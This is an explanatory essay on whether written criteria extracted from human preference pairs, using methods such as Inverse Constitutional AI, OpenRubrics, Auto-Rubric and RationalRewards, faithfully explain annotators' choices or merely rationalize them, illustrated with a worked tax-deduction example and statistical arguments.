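# Are criteria extracted from human preference pairs faithful explanations or post hoc rationalizations?

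## What a preference pair records and what a faithful explanation would be

Developers of large language models rely on human judgments of the models' answers. They very often collect these judgments by asking a person, called an annotator, to read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the mark make up a preference pair. Several recent methods extract written criteria, short rules such as "prefer the more polite answer", from large sets of these pairs to explain the annotators' choices. The open question is whether such a rule describes what influenced those choices or is only a plausible explanation produced afterward.

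In an invented preference pair, an American office worker who spent last year working from home asks whether the home office is deductible on a federal return. Response A is a cheerful two-sentence yes, which is wrong. Response B is four paragraphs long and correct. Self-employed people can take the deduction for a space they use regularly and exclusively for business, but ordinary employees cannot. The annotator picks B.

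The annotator may have known the rule and picked B for getting it right. An annotator who knows nothing about tax may have taken B's length as a sign of care, liked its layout, or favoured whichever response was on the right of the screen. The label is the same in each case. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) represents a pair as (p, rA, rB, y), where p is the prompt, rA and rB are the responses, and y is 1 if the annotator prefers A and 0 if the annotator prefers B. For the tax pair, y is 0, and the pair records nothing else from the annotator.

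More pairs help only to the extent that their responses differ in the relevant features. Movva and colleagues point out that if both responses in every pair express secular values, the dataset cannot show whether annotators prefer secular values to traditional ones. A similar problem arises when two features usually occur together. If the accurate answer is nearly always the longer one too, "prefer the accurate answer" and "prefer the longer answer" fit the choices about equally well. Underdetermination means that several different sets of criteria fit the same choices.

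### How people collect pairs, and why they want criteria

The annotation task varies by project, and most preference datasets contain no reasons for the choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants read a context, compared two AI responses side by side, chose the better one and then justified their choice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants rated their preference on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better" and could add notes. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of research reports, could not declare a tie, and wrote one to three sentences on the main reason for each choice. Their guidelines listed four dimensions to consider but deliberately left them unweighted.

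Developers use the pairs mainly for training. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer that a computer could optimize directly, so the choices serve as a proxy, as Manning's *Preference Data* explains. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from the pairs to score responses. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is σ(sA − sB), where sA and sB are the two scores and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The same kind of data also ranks finished models. On the public site Chatbot Arena, visitors vote between two models' answers, and the votes produce a leaderboard.

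Nobody can tell from a score or a leaderboard position why a response won. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from this problem and lists several uses for written criteria. Developers can use a short list of rules to label new pairs without new annotators. The list can also expose biases, such as annotators' tendency, found in earlier research, to favour an assertive answer over a truthful one. Developers can also write a separate list for each user or group and adapt a model to it.

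Criteria can also help justify rules for how AI systems should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models are intended to behave. In August 2025, OpenAI described gathering input from over 1,000 people and turning some of their disagreements with the Spec into proposed changes. It adopted some of these, deferred others and set others aside.

Some of these uses require much less of a criterion than others. Someone who wants to know what a model will learn from a dataset needs only a correlation because, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature that did not cause the choices. Justifying a rule as what people want takes more than a correlation, since "People want longer answers" would misrepresent annotators who chose long answers because they were correct. A developer who trusts that rule and trains for length will soon have long answers that are no more accurate than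 short ones, and a criterion that fitted every past choice may then stop predicting new ones.

### Faithful, post hoc and confabulated explanations

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from research on explaining the outputs of AI models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. The distinction also applies to human annotators. A faithful explanation of an annotator's judgment names what caused it, so changing that factor would change the judgment. For example, "B won because it was accurate" is faithful if B would have lost had it gotten the law wrong.

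An explanation can give sound grounds for an answer and still fail this test, because the decision may have come about in some other way. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition from the researcher Camburu that makes this explicit. Accuracy is a sound ground for preferring B, but if the annotator never checked the law, it is an unfaithful explanation of the choice. Philosophers draw much the same distinction between normative reasons, which justify an action, and motivating reasons, which guided the person who acted (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reasons for Action*). Donald Davidson argued that reasons explain actions by causing them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he saw no other way to pick out, from the many reasons a person has for an action, the one that explains it.

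The counterfactual test can miss features that influenced the choice. Suppose either B's accuracy or its length would have been enough for the annotator to choose it. Removing one feature then doesn't change the choice, even though both contributed, and only a response that lacks both would reveal their influence. Even for AI models, whose internals researchers can inspect, there is no agreed measure of faithfulness, and the available proxies can give conflicting results, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports.

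A post hoc rationalization is an explanation that someone constructs to fit a choice already made, whatever produced that choice. An annotator who chose response B for its length and one who chose it for its accuracy would both end up with "B was more accurate". The psychologist Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes this as rational action in reverse, in which a person acts and then makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible. Cushman's simplest example is an infant who pulls back from a high edge by instinct and then concludes that heights are dangerous. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't explain why the infant pulled back, because the infant didn't hold that belief at the time.

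"Post hoc" only means "afterwards", and an explanation given afterwards can be true, as an accident investigator's can. Cushman allows that people who notice their own furtive glances and flushed cheeks and conclude that they are falling in love may simply be inferring an obscure cause of their behaviour. Every criterion extracted from preference pairs is post hoc in this sense, because the extraction starts from the label. The timing therefore doesn't show whether the criterion is faithful. Plausibility is little better as evidence, since a wrong account of the tax choice can sound as reasonable as the right one.

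Confabulation is giving a reason that played no part in a choice while believing that it did, which distinguishes it from lying. *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) defines the term somewhat more broadly, as making a claim without proper grounds. Under that definition, the claim is usually false but doesn't have to be, since a person without access to the real causes of their choice can still name the right one by accident.

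Bortolotti also imagines three shoppers who each choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say that it was the brightest. Sylvia chose hers because she believed it was the brightest, so her explanation of the choice is accurate even though her belief about the stockings is false. The position influenced Roberto without his knowing it, so he confabulates. The position influenced Swati too, but she takes "why did you choose this?" as a request to justify the choice and doesn't try to trace its cause. An annotation form that asks people to explain their selection invites the same misunderstanding. An annotator may, in good faith, write the best case for B without describing what happened while reading.

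### What a criterion can describe

"Prefer the longer response" can describe how one annotator chose between two tax answers, namely by length. It can also describe a regularity across a dataset. Movva and colleagues found that on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), responses with headings, lists and bold type won about 19 percentage points more often, with length held constant. This could be true even if no voter cared about bold type, if voters liked the clear structure that tends to come with it. Movva and colleagues therefore say they cannot be sure that their features causally affect human preference.

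Finally, a criterion can describe the behaviour of a model that applies it. Findeis and colleagues extract a short list of criteria, which they call a constitution, for a language model to follow. They score the list by reconstruction accuracy, the share of the original choices that a model reproduces when it applies the list. The score also depends on the executor, the model that turns the written criteria into a choice. A rule like "prefer the more helpful answer" leaves nearly all of the judgement to the executor, which relies on its training. Much of a high score may therefore come from preferences the model already had.

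These are easy to confuse. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes prompting GPT-4o to infer the likely features that "led the annotators" to give a label. The wording is causal, but GPT-4o's output is a guess based on the text and the label. Findeis and colleagues are more careful, and warn that their constitutions "cannot claim to reconstruct an individual's true reasoning process".

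It also matters whether a model inferred the criterion or the annotator stated it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives a real example from HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators wrote down their reasons. A user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer one and cited tone, writing that the shorter one seemed a little snarky and that its request to rephrase the problem in English seemed dismissive. Without that note, the obvious inference would be that the annotator preferred the longer response for its extra detail.

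Bell and colleagues call these the actual reasons, which slightly overstates the case. The annotator's note is better evidence than the model's guess because the annotator made the choice, but the note is also an explanation of a choice and could in principle be a rationalization. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had participants rank four responses to a prompt, then rate six ready-made criteria and, if they wished, write their own. They present the result as a record of why people chose as they did, but concede that participants differ in how well they can articulate what they want and that the ready-made criteria may have anchored them.

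The annotator may also have had no settled preference to explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often construct a preference during the task from whatever stands out, and sometimes answer without having one. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A constructed preference still has causes, so an explanation can be faithful to the choice made in one sitting but wrong about what the person values in general. If the annotator had no preference, any criterion that attributes a value to them is mistaken. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that choices between clearly better and worse responses probably rest on stable preferences. The tax pair is likely such a choice for an annotator who knows the law.

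### Ways of testing an explanation

The most common test is whether the criteria predict choices that were not used to produce them. Hitzig and colleagues report that people preferred the response their criteria scored higher a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the tax pair, this test cannot distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for length, because both predict B. Where annotators wrote down their reasons, researchers can check whether the extracted criteria match them, but a match is weak evidence if the written reasons are unreliable.

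Wu tested the reasons themselves, using a method from psychology. On some trials, annotators had to justify their choice on a page that showed the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Failing to notice the swap is called choice blindness, and annotators who then praise the rejected response are defending a choice they never made.

Another check is to compare how much people say accuracy matters to them, relative to length, with weights estimated from a long run of their choices. Psychologists call this kind of estimation policy capturing. A mismatch may mean that people describe themselves badly, or that the responses they saw hardly differed in the quality they say they care about.

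The most direct test is to cut Response B to two accurate sentences, pad the wrong answer in Response A to four paragraphs, and ask the annotator to choose again. If the choice switches to the long wrong answer, length influenced it more than accuracy did. But the original annotator may remember the first version, so a clean comparison needs new annotators. Its result then describes them as a group and leaves some doubt about why the original annotator picked B.

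## Inverse Constitutional AI: principles that reconstruct the choices

In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, people write a short list of principles and a language model uses it to judge responses. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), by Findeis and colleagues, instead starts from choices that annotators have already made and searches for a list of principles that lets a model reproduce those choices. A typical principle is "select the more polite output".

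Call the annotators' original choices p, a candidate constitution c, and the executor M. The choices that M makes when it applies c are pM(c). ICAI looks for the constitution that solves

argmax over c of agreement(p, pM(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

where agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match, and |c| is the number of principles. This percentage is the reconstruction accuracy. The limit n, usually five, keeps the list short enough to read and stops it from recording every choice separately.

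Nothing in the formula refers to the annotator's reasoning. A principle earns its place by helping M guess the label.

### The five steps

Nobody can try every possible list, so the ICAI algorithm approximates the search.

1. Generation. A language model reads one pair at a time, sees which response won, and proposes rules of ten words or less that might explain the choice. A second prompt tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses and asks for rules that pick out a fault, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds.
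2. Clustering. The program turns each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar rules.
3. Subsampling. It keeps one rule at random from each group, which removes near-duplicates.
4. Testing. The model applies every remaining rule to every pair and answers with the first response, the second, or "not relevant". The program compares these votes with the annotators' labels.
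5. Filtering. The program drops rules that don't help, along with any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

For the tax pair in which the annotator chose the long, correct answer, the model might generate "select the response that explains who qualifies" and "select the response that gives more detail". The model is shown the annotator's choice before it makes these guesses, which may influence what it proposes. Later steps check the guesses against other pairs.

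The method's accuracy depends mostly on that check. When Findeis and colleagues replaced testing and filtering with a random draw from the candidates, reconstruction accuracy fell from 87% to 52% on one artificial dataset, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the discarded rules were bound to be poor because one of the prompts asks for faults. Even so, a rule that sounds like a reasonable explanation of one choice often does little to explain others.

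### Planted rules

The rules behind human annotators' choices are unknown, so a constitution can't be checked against them. Findeis and colleagues therefore built three datasets whose labels came from known rules. Each had 30 pairs, ten for each of three rules. The first dataset used rules that were unlikely to reflect the existing preferences of people or models: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. In one pair, two short comic stories differ in whether the pet is a cat or a dog, and the cat story is labeled as preferred. In the second dataset, the labels favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third dataset reversed those labels.

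The table gives the average results of these tests and of tests on human choices from the AlpacaEval dataset. "Without a list" means that the model picked the response it judged better.

| Choices to reconstruct | Executor | Without a list | With a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: cats, colours, ice cream | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 38% | 87% |
| Planted: truthful, helpful, polite | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 92% |
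| Planted: the same, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0% | 84% |
| Human choices | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| Human choices, reversed | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| Human choices, reversed | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |

The planted rules are the best evidence that ICAI can produce a faithful explanation, because the cause of each label is known. Swapping the cat and the dog switches the label, so if the method returns "select the response that features a cat", it has identified what produced the choice. Accuracy on human data, however high, cannot show that a principle produced the choices.

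The recovered lists are mostly close to the rules, with some misses. The lowest-scoring list for the first dataset includes "select the response that suggests a tangy treat for refreshment", though tanginess was never a rule. This principle works because a sentence recommending lemon ice cream is likely to mention tanginess, but it would fail if a response described a raspberry sorbet as tangy.

Two of the five principles in the highest-scoring list favour blue, although the stated rule was green over blue. That list presumably earned the top reported score of 97%, which would be impossible if the executor followed it and ten of the 30 labels favoured green. The instructions for generating the data name the preferred option first for pets and ice cream, and they name blue first for colours. The labels therefore probably favoured blue, and the written description has the rule backwards. If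 so, the method recovered the correct preference, and such a discrepancy can be detected only when the rule was planted.

This success may not extend to people. The planted labels contained no mistakes, each pair involved a single rule, and the rules never conflicted. Each rule was also short enough for a model to guess from one example. A human annotator may weigh several features at once, weigh them differently for a poem than for a tax question, or have no settled preference.

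Findeis and colleagues also scored these lists on the same 30 pairs that produced them, so part of the accuracy could be luck. If the 30 labels had come from coin flips, a principle that applies to every pair would have about a 5% chance of matching 20 or more of them. A pool of 100 unrelated principles would then contain about five that look at least 67% accurate, enough to fill a constitution even though none of them would explain the labels.

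### Human choices

The AlpacaEval test avoids that problem. Its dataset has 648 pairs, each labelled by four annotators, and Findeis and colleagues used the majority vote as the label. They drew 65 pairs to build a constitution and another 65 to test it, and repeated the whole procedure six times.

On the original labels, GPT-4o matched people slightly less often with a constitution (68%) than without one (73%). A constitution can describe the annotators correctly and still produce this result, because developers had already trained the model on similar human preferences, which left little to add. But then the score is almost no evidence about the constitution's accuracy, since one made of pleasant generalities might do just as well.

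Reversing the labels removes the model's advantage, since GPT-4o alone agrees with only 27% of the reversed labels. A constitution raises this to 66%, so it must carry some information. With 324 pairs for building the constitution and 324 for testing it, agreement was 61%. But very little information would be enough. Flipping all of GPT-4o's unaided choices gives 72%, so the single principle "pick the worse response" could in theory beat the whole constitution. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles may bring out an "opposite persona" in the model, making it reverse its usual judgement even on pairs that no principle covers. If so, much of the 66% comes from reversing GPT-4o's own preferences.

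The principles from the original labels are not very reassuring either. The best-performing constitution begins with "select the response that includes redundant information". When the team later tested a nearly identical principle on all of AlpacaEval with a smaller model, it matched the annotators' choice in only 45% of the relevant pairs, though there were fewer than 50 of these. On two much larger datasets, the figures were 40% and 35%. Annotators seem, if anything, to have disliked redundancy, contrary to what a sample of 65 pairs had suggested.

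Findeis and colleagues also wrote constitutions for two individual users of Chatbot Arena, from 12 choices by one and nine by the other. Each constitution made the model agree more with its own user, but by only about one choice for the first and an average of half a choice for the second. One principle favours the response that "provides context about the word 'plagiarism'", which describes a particular conversation more than the user's general preferences.

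Another experiment used PRISM, a dataset of conversations on value-laden topics with annotators from many countries. Annotators born in one region had ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and the constitution generated by ICAI attributed this to a preference for concise answers. It reconstructed 77% of their choices, against 58% without it. However, the experiment included only the 30 pairs in which these annotators chose Mistral-7b over another model. A principle favoring any trait that distinguishes Mistral-7b's answers would reconstruct those choices, so if the model tends to be brief, "prefer the concise answer" would fit even if the annotators valued something else about it.

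### Length and lists

Larger datasets make lucky matches much less likely. Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the ones that looked like possible biases, and tested them on more than 13,000 pairs. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of relevant pairs in which the principle matched the annotator's choice, and the figure in brackets is the share of pairs to which the principle was relevant.

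| "Select the response that…" | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 52% (80%) | 57% (97%) | 58% (97%) |
| provides a numbered list format | 73% (12%) | 62% (46%) | 72% (18%) |
| presents a definitive stance without nuance | 59% (11%) | 57% (11%) | 49% (31%) |
| emphasizes neutrality over providing information | 50% (2%) | 41% (10%) | 58% (46%) |

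Numbered lists predict the preferred response better than length does where they apply, but length applies to nearly every pair. ICAI ranks principles by correct votes minus incorrect ones. On PRISM, length has a net score of about 1,120 votes and numbered lists about 570, so the resulting constitution would list length first.

The wording of the length principle is suspect, because an annotator is unlikely to choose a response for being overly lengthy. The principle was relevant to 97% of Chatbot Arena pairs, and responses can't have been overly long in nearly all of them, so the model was probably voting for the longer one. "Select the more thorough response" might have produced nearly the same votes. The data support a link between length and winning, but the disapproval in "overly" may well come from the prompt that asks for faults.

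*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a successor toolkit, reuses much of ICAI's procedure to measure traits one at a time. Findeis and colleagues applied it to 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. Their measure runs from −1 to 1 and combines how often a trait is relevant with how far it agrees with people's choices beyond chance. More structured formatting scored 0.17, greater length 0.16 and greater factual correctness 0.11. For a trait relevant to every pair, 0.16 means agreement with people's choices on 58% of pairs. They describe such traits as "encouraged" by the data, and explain in a footnote that this means only correlation, with no claim about cause or intent.

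So the same choices go with length and with accuracy, just as in the tax pair.

### Two principles that fit the same choices

Suppose an annotator compares 100 pairs of tax answers. The more accurate answer is longer in 95 pairs and shorter in the other five. The annotator ignores length and picks the more accurate answer 65% of the time. The other choices are mistakes, perhaps caused by haste or misreading. An executor then applies "prefer the accurate answer" and "prefer the longer answer" without error.

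The accuracy principle should reconstruct 65% of the choices. The length principle matches the annotator 65% of the time in the 95 pairs where it points to the accurate answer, and 35% of the time in the five where it points to the inaccurate one:

0.95 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 0.6175 + 0.0175 = 0.635

The false explanation is expected to score 63.5%, only one and a half points below the true one. In any actual set of 100 choices, it may well score higher. Both principles make identical predictions on the 95 pairs, so those pairs cannot separate them, however the annotator chose. Only the other five count. If the annotator picks the accurate answer in k of the five, the accuracy principle gets k of them right and the length principle gets 5 − k. Length wins when k is 0, 1 or 2:

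- k = 0: 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.005
- k = 1: 5 × 0.65 × 0.35⁴ ≈ 0.049
- k = 2: 10 × 0.65² × 0.35³ ≈ 0.181

These add up to about 0.235, so in roughly 24% of such datasets, a method that ranks principles by how well they reconstruct the choices will put length above accuracy, even though the annotator never considered length.

Collecting more pairs of the same kind helps slowly. With 500 pairs, 25 would separate the two principles, and the chance that length beats accuracy falls to about 6%. Twenty-five pairs chosen so that the accurate answer is the shorter one would work as well as those 500. A sample of 65 ordinary pairs, the size used in the AlpacaEval test, would contain only about three that separate the principles, and length would win about 28% of the time. If some third feature, such as a mention of exceptions to the tax rule, accompanied the accurate answer in every pair, it could not be distinguished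 from accuracy, however many such pairs were collected.

Something similar happens with real constitutions. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) ran ICAI on the same PRISM data with two different models. DeepSeek v3.1's list focuses on relationships, understanding the user's concern and staying in character. GPT-4o mini's includes inviting the user to elaborate and giving advice on managing cash flow. The two lists reconstructed 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices, so the scores don't show which list is closer to the truth. Clifford and colleagues chose this example because the scores were so close. The near tie also depends on having a language model apply each list. When the principles' votes are simply counted, the scores are 65% and 61%, so GPT-4o mini may have been compensating for a weaker list.

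Findeis and colleagues don't claim that their principles caused the annotators' choices. They cite the statistician Leo Breiman's "Rashomon effect", in which several quite different models fit the same data equally well. Their software displays a warning about misinterpretation whenever it produces a constitution. They are especially worried about explanations of what demographic groups prefer, since someone could pick whichever well-fitting constitution best suits a prejudice.

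Findeis and colleagues argue that an undesirable principle is worth knowing about even if no annotator used it, because a reward model may learn it from the data anyway. This is a sound defence of ICAI as a way to inspect training data. But, as they also point out, a constitution free of harmful principles is not evidence that the dataset is free of them.

### From a list to a choice

Suppose ICAI returned three principles for the tax answers: prefer the accurate response, prefer the shorter one, and prefer the friendlier one. Response A is short, cheerful and wrong, while Response B is long and correct. If the principles have equal weight, A wins two to one. If accuracy takes priority, B wins. The list is compatible with either choice, so it can't explain why the annotator chose one over the other. A faithful explanation must also let us predict what the annotator would have chosen if B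 had been wrong or A had been longer, which we can't do without a rule for combining the principles.

In practice, the executor supplies the rule. Clifford and colleagues measured how much this matters by keeping the principles fixed and changing the executor. They paired AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six language models and selected up to 30 principles for each of the 18 combinations. One executor was a language model that read the whole list and picked a response. Another used a model to apply each principle separately and a program to take the majority vote.

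These two executors agreed on 73% of new pairs. The language model matched the annotators on 64.5% and the majority vote on 60.7%. Each pair has only two possible labels, so whenever the executors disagree, exactly one of them matches the annotator. It follows that both matched the annotator on

(64.5 + 60.7 + 73.4 − 100) / 2 ≈ 49%

of pairs. A single constitution reproduced about two-thirds of the choices under one executor, but only about half of them under both.

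Clifford and colleagues think the language model did better partly because it could ignore weak principles, interpret vague ones and settle conflicts using its own preferences. Some of the score therefore reflects the judge rather than the principles. Findeis and colleagues had seen a related effect after giving several models the same GPT-4o constitution for the reversed AlpacaEval labels. GPT-4o reached 70% with it, while Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku both reached about 59%.

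Models also disagree about what a single principle means. Clifford and colleagues had different models apply the same principle to the same pair. When both models rated the principle as relevant, they favoured the same response 72% of the time with ordinary ICAI principles and 73% with improved ones. Some of this disagreement is noise, since a single model repeating the task agreed with itself only about 81% of the time. The rest suggests that models interpret the wording differently. For example, one model may take "more helpful" to mean more detail and another fewer digressions, while the annotator may have meant neither.

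Better principles narrow the gap between executors. The improved procedure, called ICAI+, discards weak candidates early and asks the model to rewrite middling ones after seeing pairs where they succeed and pairs where they fail. Ordinary ICAI had produced principles such as a preference for more specific hashtags. A typical ICAI+ principle favours the most accurate and thorough answer on the essentials, "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". The "unless" clause puts part of the combining rule into the principle. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose from 73% to 78%, and the majority vote became nearly as accurate as the model, at 64.6% against 65.5%. By the same arithmetic as before, both were now right on about 54% of choices.

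This makes a constitution easier to audit, since anyone can recount a vote, but it is less clear whether it makes the constitution more faithful. Adding exceptions until a rule fits the known choices can easily produce a rationalization. Testing on new pairs guards against exceptions that fit only by luck, but a refined rule about length could still pass when the real reason for the choices was accuracy. The exceptions also need interpreting, since somebody has to decide when detail becomes excessive, and models agreed slightly less often about whether the refined principles were relevant at all.

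A program could also learn the combining rule from the data. Clifford and colleagues tried decision trees, which apply a series of tests to each pair to reach a choice. These generally did worse than majority vote, and a short proof may explain why. A tree that exactly reproduces a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points. With 29 principles, that is 16,384, too many for anyone to read. A fixed order of priority among 29 principles needs only 59 end points. A small, readable tree will therefore tend to look like an order of priority, even if the annotator was adding up many minor considerations. Its structure may reflect the limit on its size rather than the annotator's reasoning.

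### Several rationales for each choice

Some variants of ICAI change where the candidate principles come from. Bell and colleagues add reasons that the annotators wrote. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) still uses generated reasons but collects more of them by staging a debate between several personas about each pair. It derives principles from the competing rationales, and a language model or a decision tree then uses these principles to predict choices. The motive is reasonable, since someone comparing two short stories may care about plot, style and originality together, and a single quick explanation will probably miss some of these.

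Kingslin and colleagues report that their method yields "a more faithful preference structure" on two collections of preferences about creative work. Their evidence is that it predicts preferences better on average than the methods they compared it with, and that language models prefer the constitutions it produces. Better prediction is a gain, but a false principle can also predict well, as the tax example shows. Approval from language models is evidence that the constitutions are plausible. Neither result shows whether the annotators would have chosen differently if the features named in the principles had been different.

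A debate produces more candidate principles, which makes it more likely that the true cause of a choice is among them and can enter the constitution. It also produces more principles that fit the choices by chance. In the coin-flip example, going from 100 unrelated candidates to 400 would raise the number that look at least 67% accurate from about five to about 20. The personas' reasons for disagreeing with one another also may not be the ones the annotator weighed.

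When Findeis and colleagues generated only one candidate per pair from a single neutral prompt in the original ICAI experiments, accuracy fell from 84% to 63% on the reversed planted rules but only from 66.4% to 65.9% on the reversed human choices. Extra candidates helped when there was a simple rule to find, although part of that benefit probably came from prompting for faults. Running the persona debate on pairs with planted rules would show whether its extra rationales include the real rule more often or only provide more ways to fit the labels.

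## Rubric generators that are told which response won

Inverse Constitutional AI shows a model the winning response before asking it for rules. Many methods from 2025 and 2026 start the same way but produce a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring responses, often written for a single prompt. Developers typically show a model the prompt, both responses and the label, ask for criteria that account for the result, and keep those that lead an executor to the same winner. They like this approach because preference pairs are plentiful and rubrics written by experts are expensive.

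### OpenRubrics

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) instructs the model to copy out the prompt's explicit demands as "hard rules", list the concrete reasons why the chosen response is superior, and then rewrite each reason as a general principle. The model must replace an observation such as "the chosen response correctly stated that Zeus is a myth" with a principle about factual accuracy.

The instruction presupposes that the chosen response is better and that the reasons are in the text. For the tax pair, the model might write one principle about accuracy and another about sufficient detail. It would probably write the same two if the annotator had picked Response B because it was on the right of the screen.

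A model is then given the rubric and judges the pair, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the verdict doesn't match the label. They introduce this filter by noting that not all rubrics "faithfully capture the human preference signal", but it checks only whether the verdict matches on the pair that produced the rubric. It also doesn't compare that verdict with one reached without a rubric. If the model would have picked the winner in 70% of pairs without a rubric, about 70% of rubrics that have no effect on its verdict will pass.

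Liu and colleagues use the surviving rubrics to train two models, one that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and one that applies it. Neither is given labels after training. Together they averaged 70.1% across a set of benchmarks, 8.4 points above the best existing reward model of similar size. Without this training, the same base model scored 57.7% writing and applying rubrics. The method therefore helps predict choices in new pairs.

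For some of the pairs, no annotator chose the winning response, so a rubric could not describe an annotator's reasons. Two reward models ranked the responses to the scientific and medical questions, and a program checked whether responses to some instruction-following prompts obeyed the instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect the biases of the models and datasets behind them.

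### Auto-Rubric: criteria from 70 pairs

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a method in which the model revises any rubric that fails to reproduce its pair's label, up to ten times. With these revisions, the share of rubrics that reproduced the label rose from 86.1% to 95.8% on pairs labelled by people, and from 93.9% to 99.2% on pairs labelled by GPT-4. Xie and colleagues say the resulting criteria "can provably explain observed preferences".

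Retries make that proof easier to obtain. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of getting the executor to pick the labelled winner. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, even if the annotator chose the wrong response by mistake.

The next step compresses the pool of criteria. A program represents the meaning of each criterion as a vector and selects a set R that maximizes

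½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

where the columns of E are the vectors, |R| is the number of criteria and ε is a tolerance. The value is high when the vectors point in different directions, so the program favours criteria that differ from those it already has. Labels don't enter this formula. The process stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria, which a model then organized under five headings such as factual accuracy and clear structure.

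With these criteria, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on the benchmark RewardBench2, using a majority of ten votes. A reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. The table compares Auto-Rubric with other kinds of guidance on the same benchmark.

| Guidance given to the executor | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 75.6% |
| An expert's prompt, adapted from Arena-Hard | 78.9% | 83.2% |
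| Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.7% | 82.6% |
| Auto-Rubric, from human labels | 80.9% | 82.3% |
| Auto-Rubric, from GPT-4 labels | 80.5% | 80.7% |

The expert's prompt didn't come from these preference pairs, yet it achieves most of the gain for the smaller model and does better than Auto-Rubric for the larger one. So a high score doesn't show that the criteria explain the 70 choices. They may mainly prompt the executor to check for things that nearly everyone wants from an answer. Human and GPT-4 labels gave similar results, which fits this reading but would also fit if people and GPT-4 judged by similar standards. Xie and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure five times on different samples of pairs. Each run produced a different rubric set, but the scores for Qwen3-32B had a standard deviation of only 0.35 points.

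Xie and colleagues run one counterfactual test, in which they remove each rubric heading in turn and measure how far accuracy falls. Removing clarity and structure lowers it by 7.1 points. This is decent evidence about what influences the executor, but not about what influenced the annotators, who made their choices without the rubric.

### Predictive sufficiency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, state the view behind the recipe most clearly. They give a large "teacher" model pairs of generated images with labels showing which image a person preferred, and it writes a rationale for each choice. They call a rationale explanatory if it has "predictive sufficiency", meaning that it contains enough information to predict the preference. To check this, they give the teacher its rationale back without the label and ask which image won. About 72% of rationales pass. A smaller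 "student" model then learns to write such rationales without seeing the label.

In their notation, x is the pair of images and the request, y is the human preference and z is the rationale. Training aims to maximize

E[log P(y | x, z)] − D(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

The first term is high when the rationale makes the preference easy to predict. The second term subtracts the distance between the rationales the teacher generates when given the preference and those the student generates without it.

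There is a good case for telling the teacher which image won. The data don't include the annotator's thoughts, so a rationale can only be tested against the label. A rationale that clearly favours the losing image is unlikely to explain the choice, and the hint helps the teacher avoid writing one. Knowing the outcome needn't corrupt an explanation either, since accident investigators know the outcome and can still identify its cause.

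The student's performance strengthens the case, because the student isn't given the label and so its reasons can't be justifications of it. On the image-editing part of GenAI-Bench, its verdicts matched people's preferences 80.1% of the time, compared with 76.3% for its teacher. A student of the same size that was trained from the teacher without the hints and the check reached 62.8%. Part of that gap may come from learning correct verdicts instead of the teacher's mistakes, regardless of the reasons given. But a 7B version of RationalRewards also beat EditReward, a 7B model that outputs scores without rationales, by 75.7% to 65.7%, so writing out reasons probably helps with prediction.

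### What sufficiency leaves out

In the tax pair, a rationale that named accuracy, length or position on the screen would pass the check, whatever the annotator's real reason.

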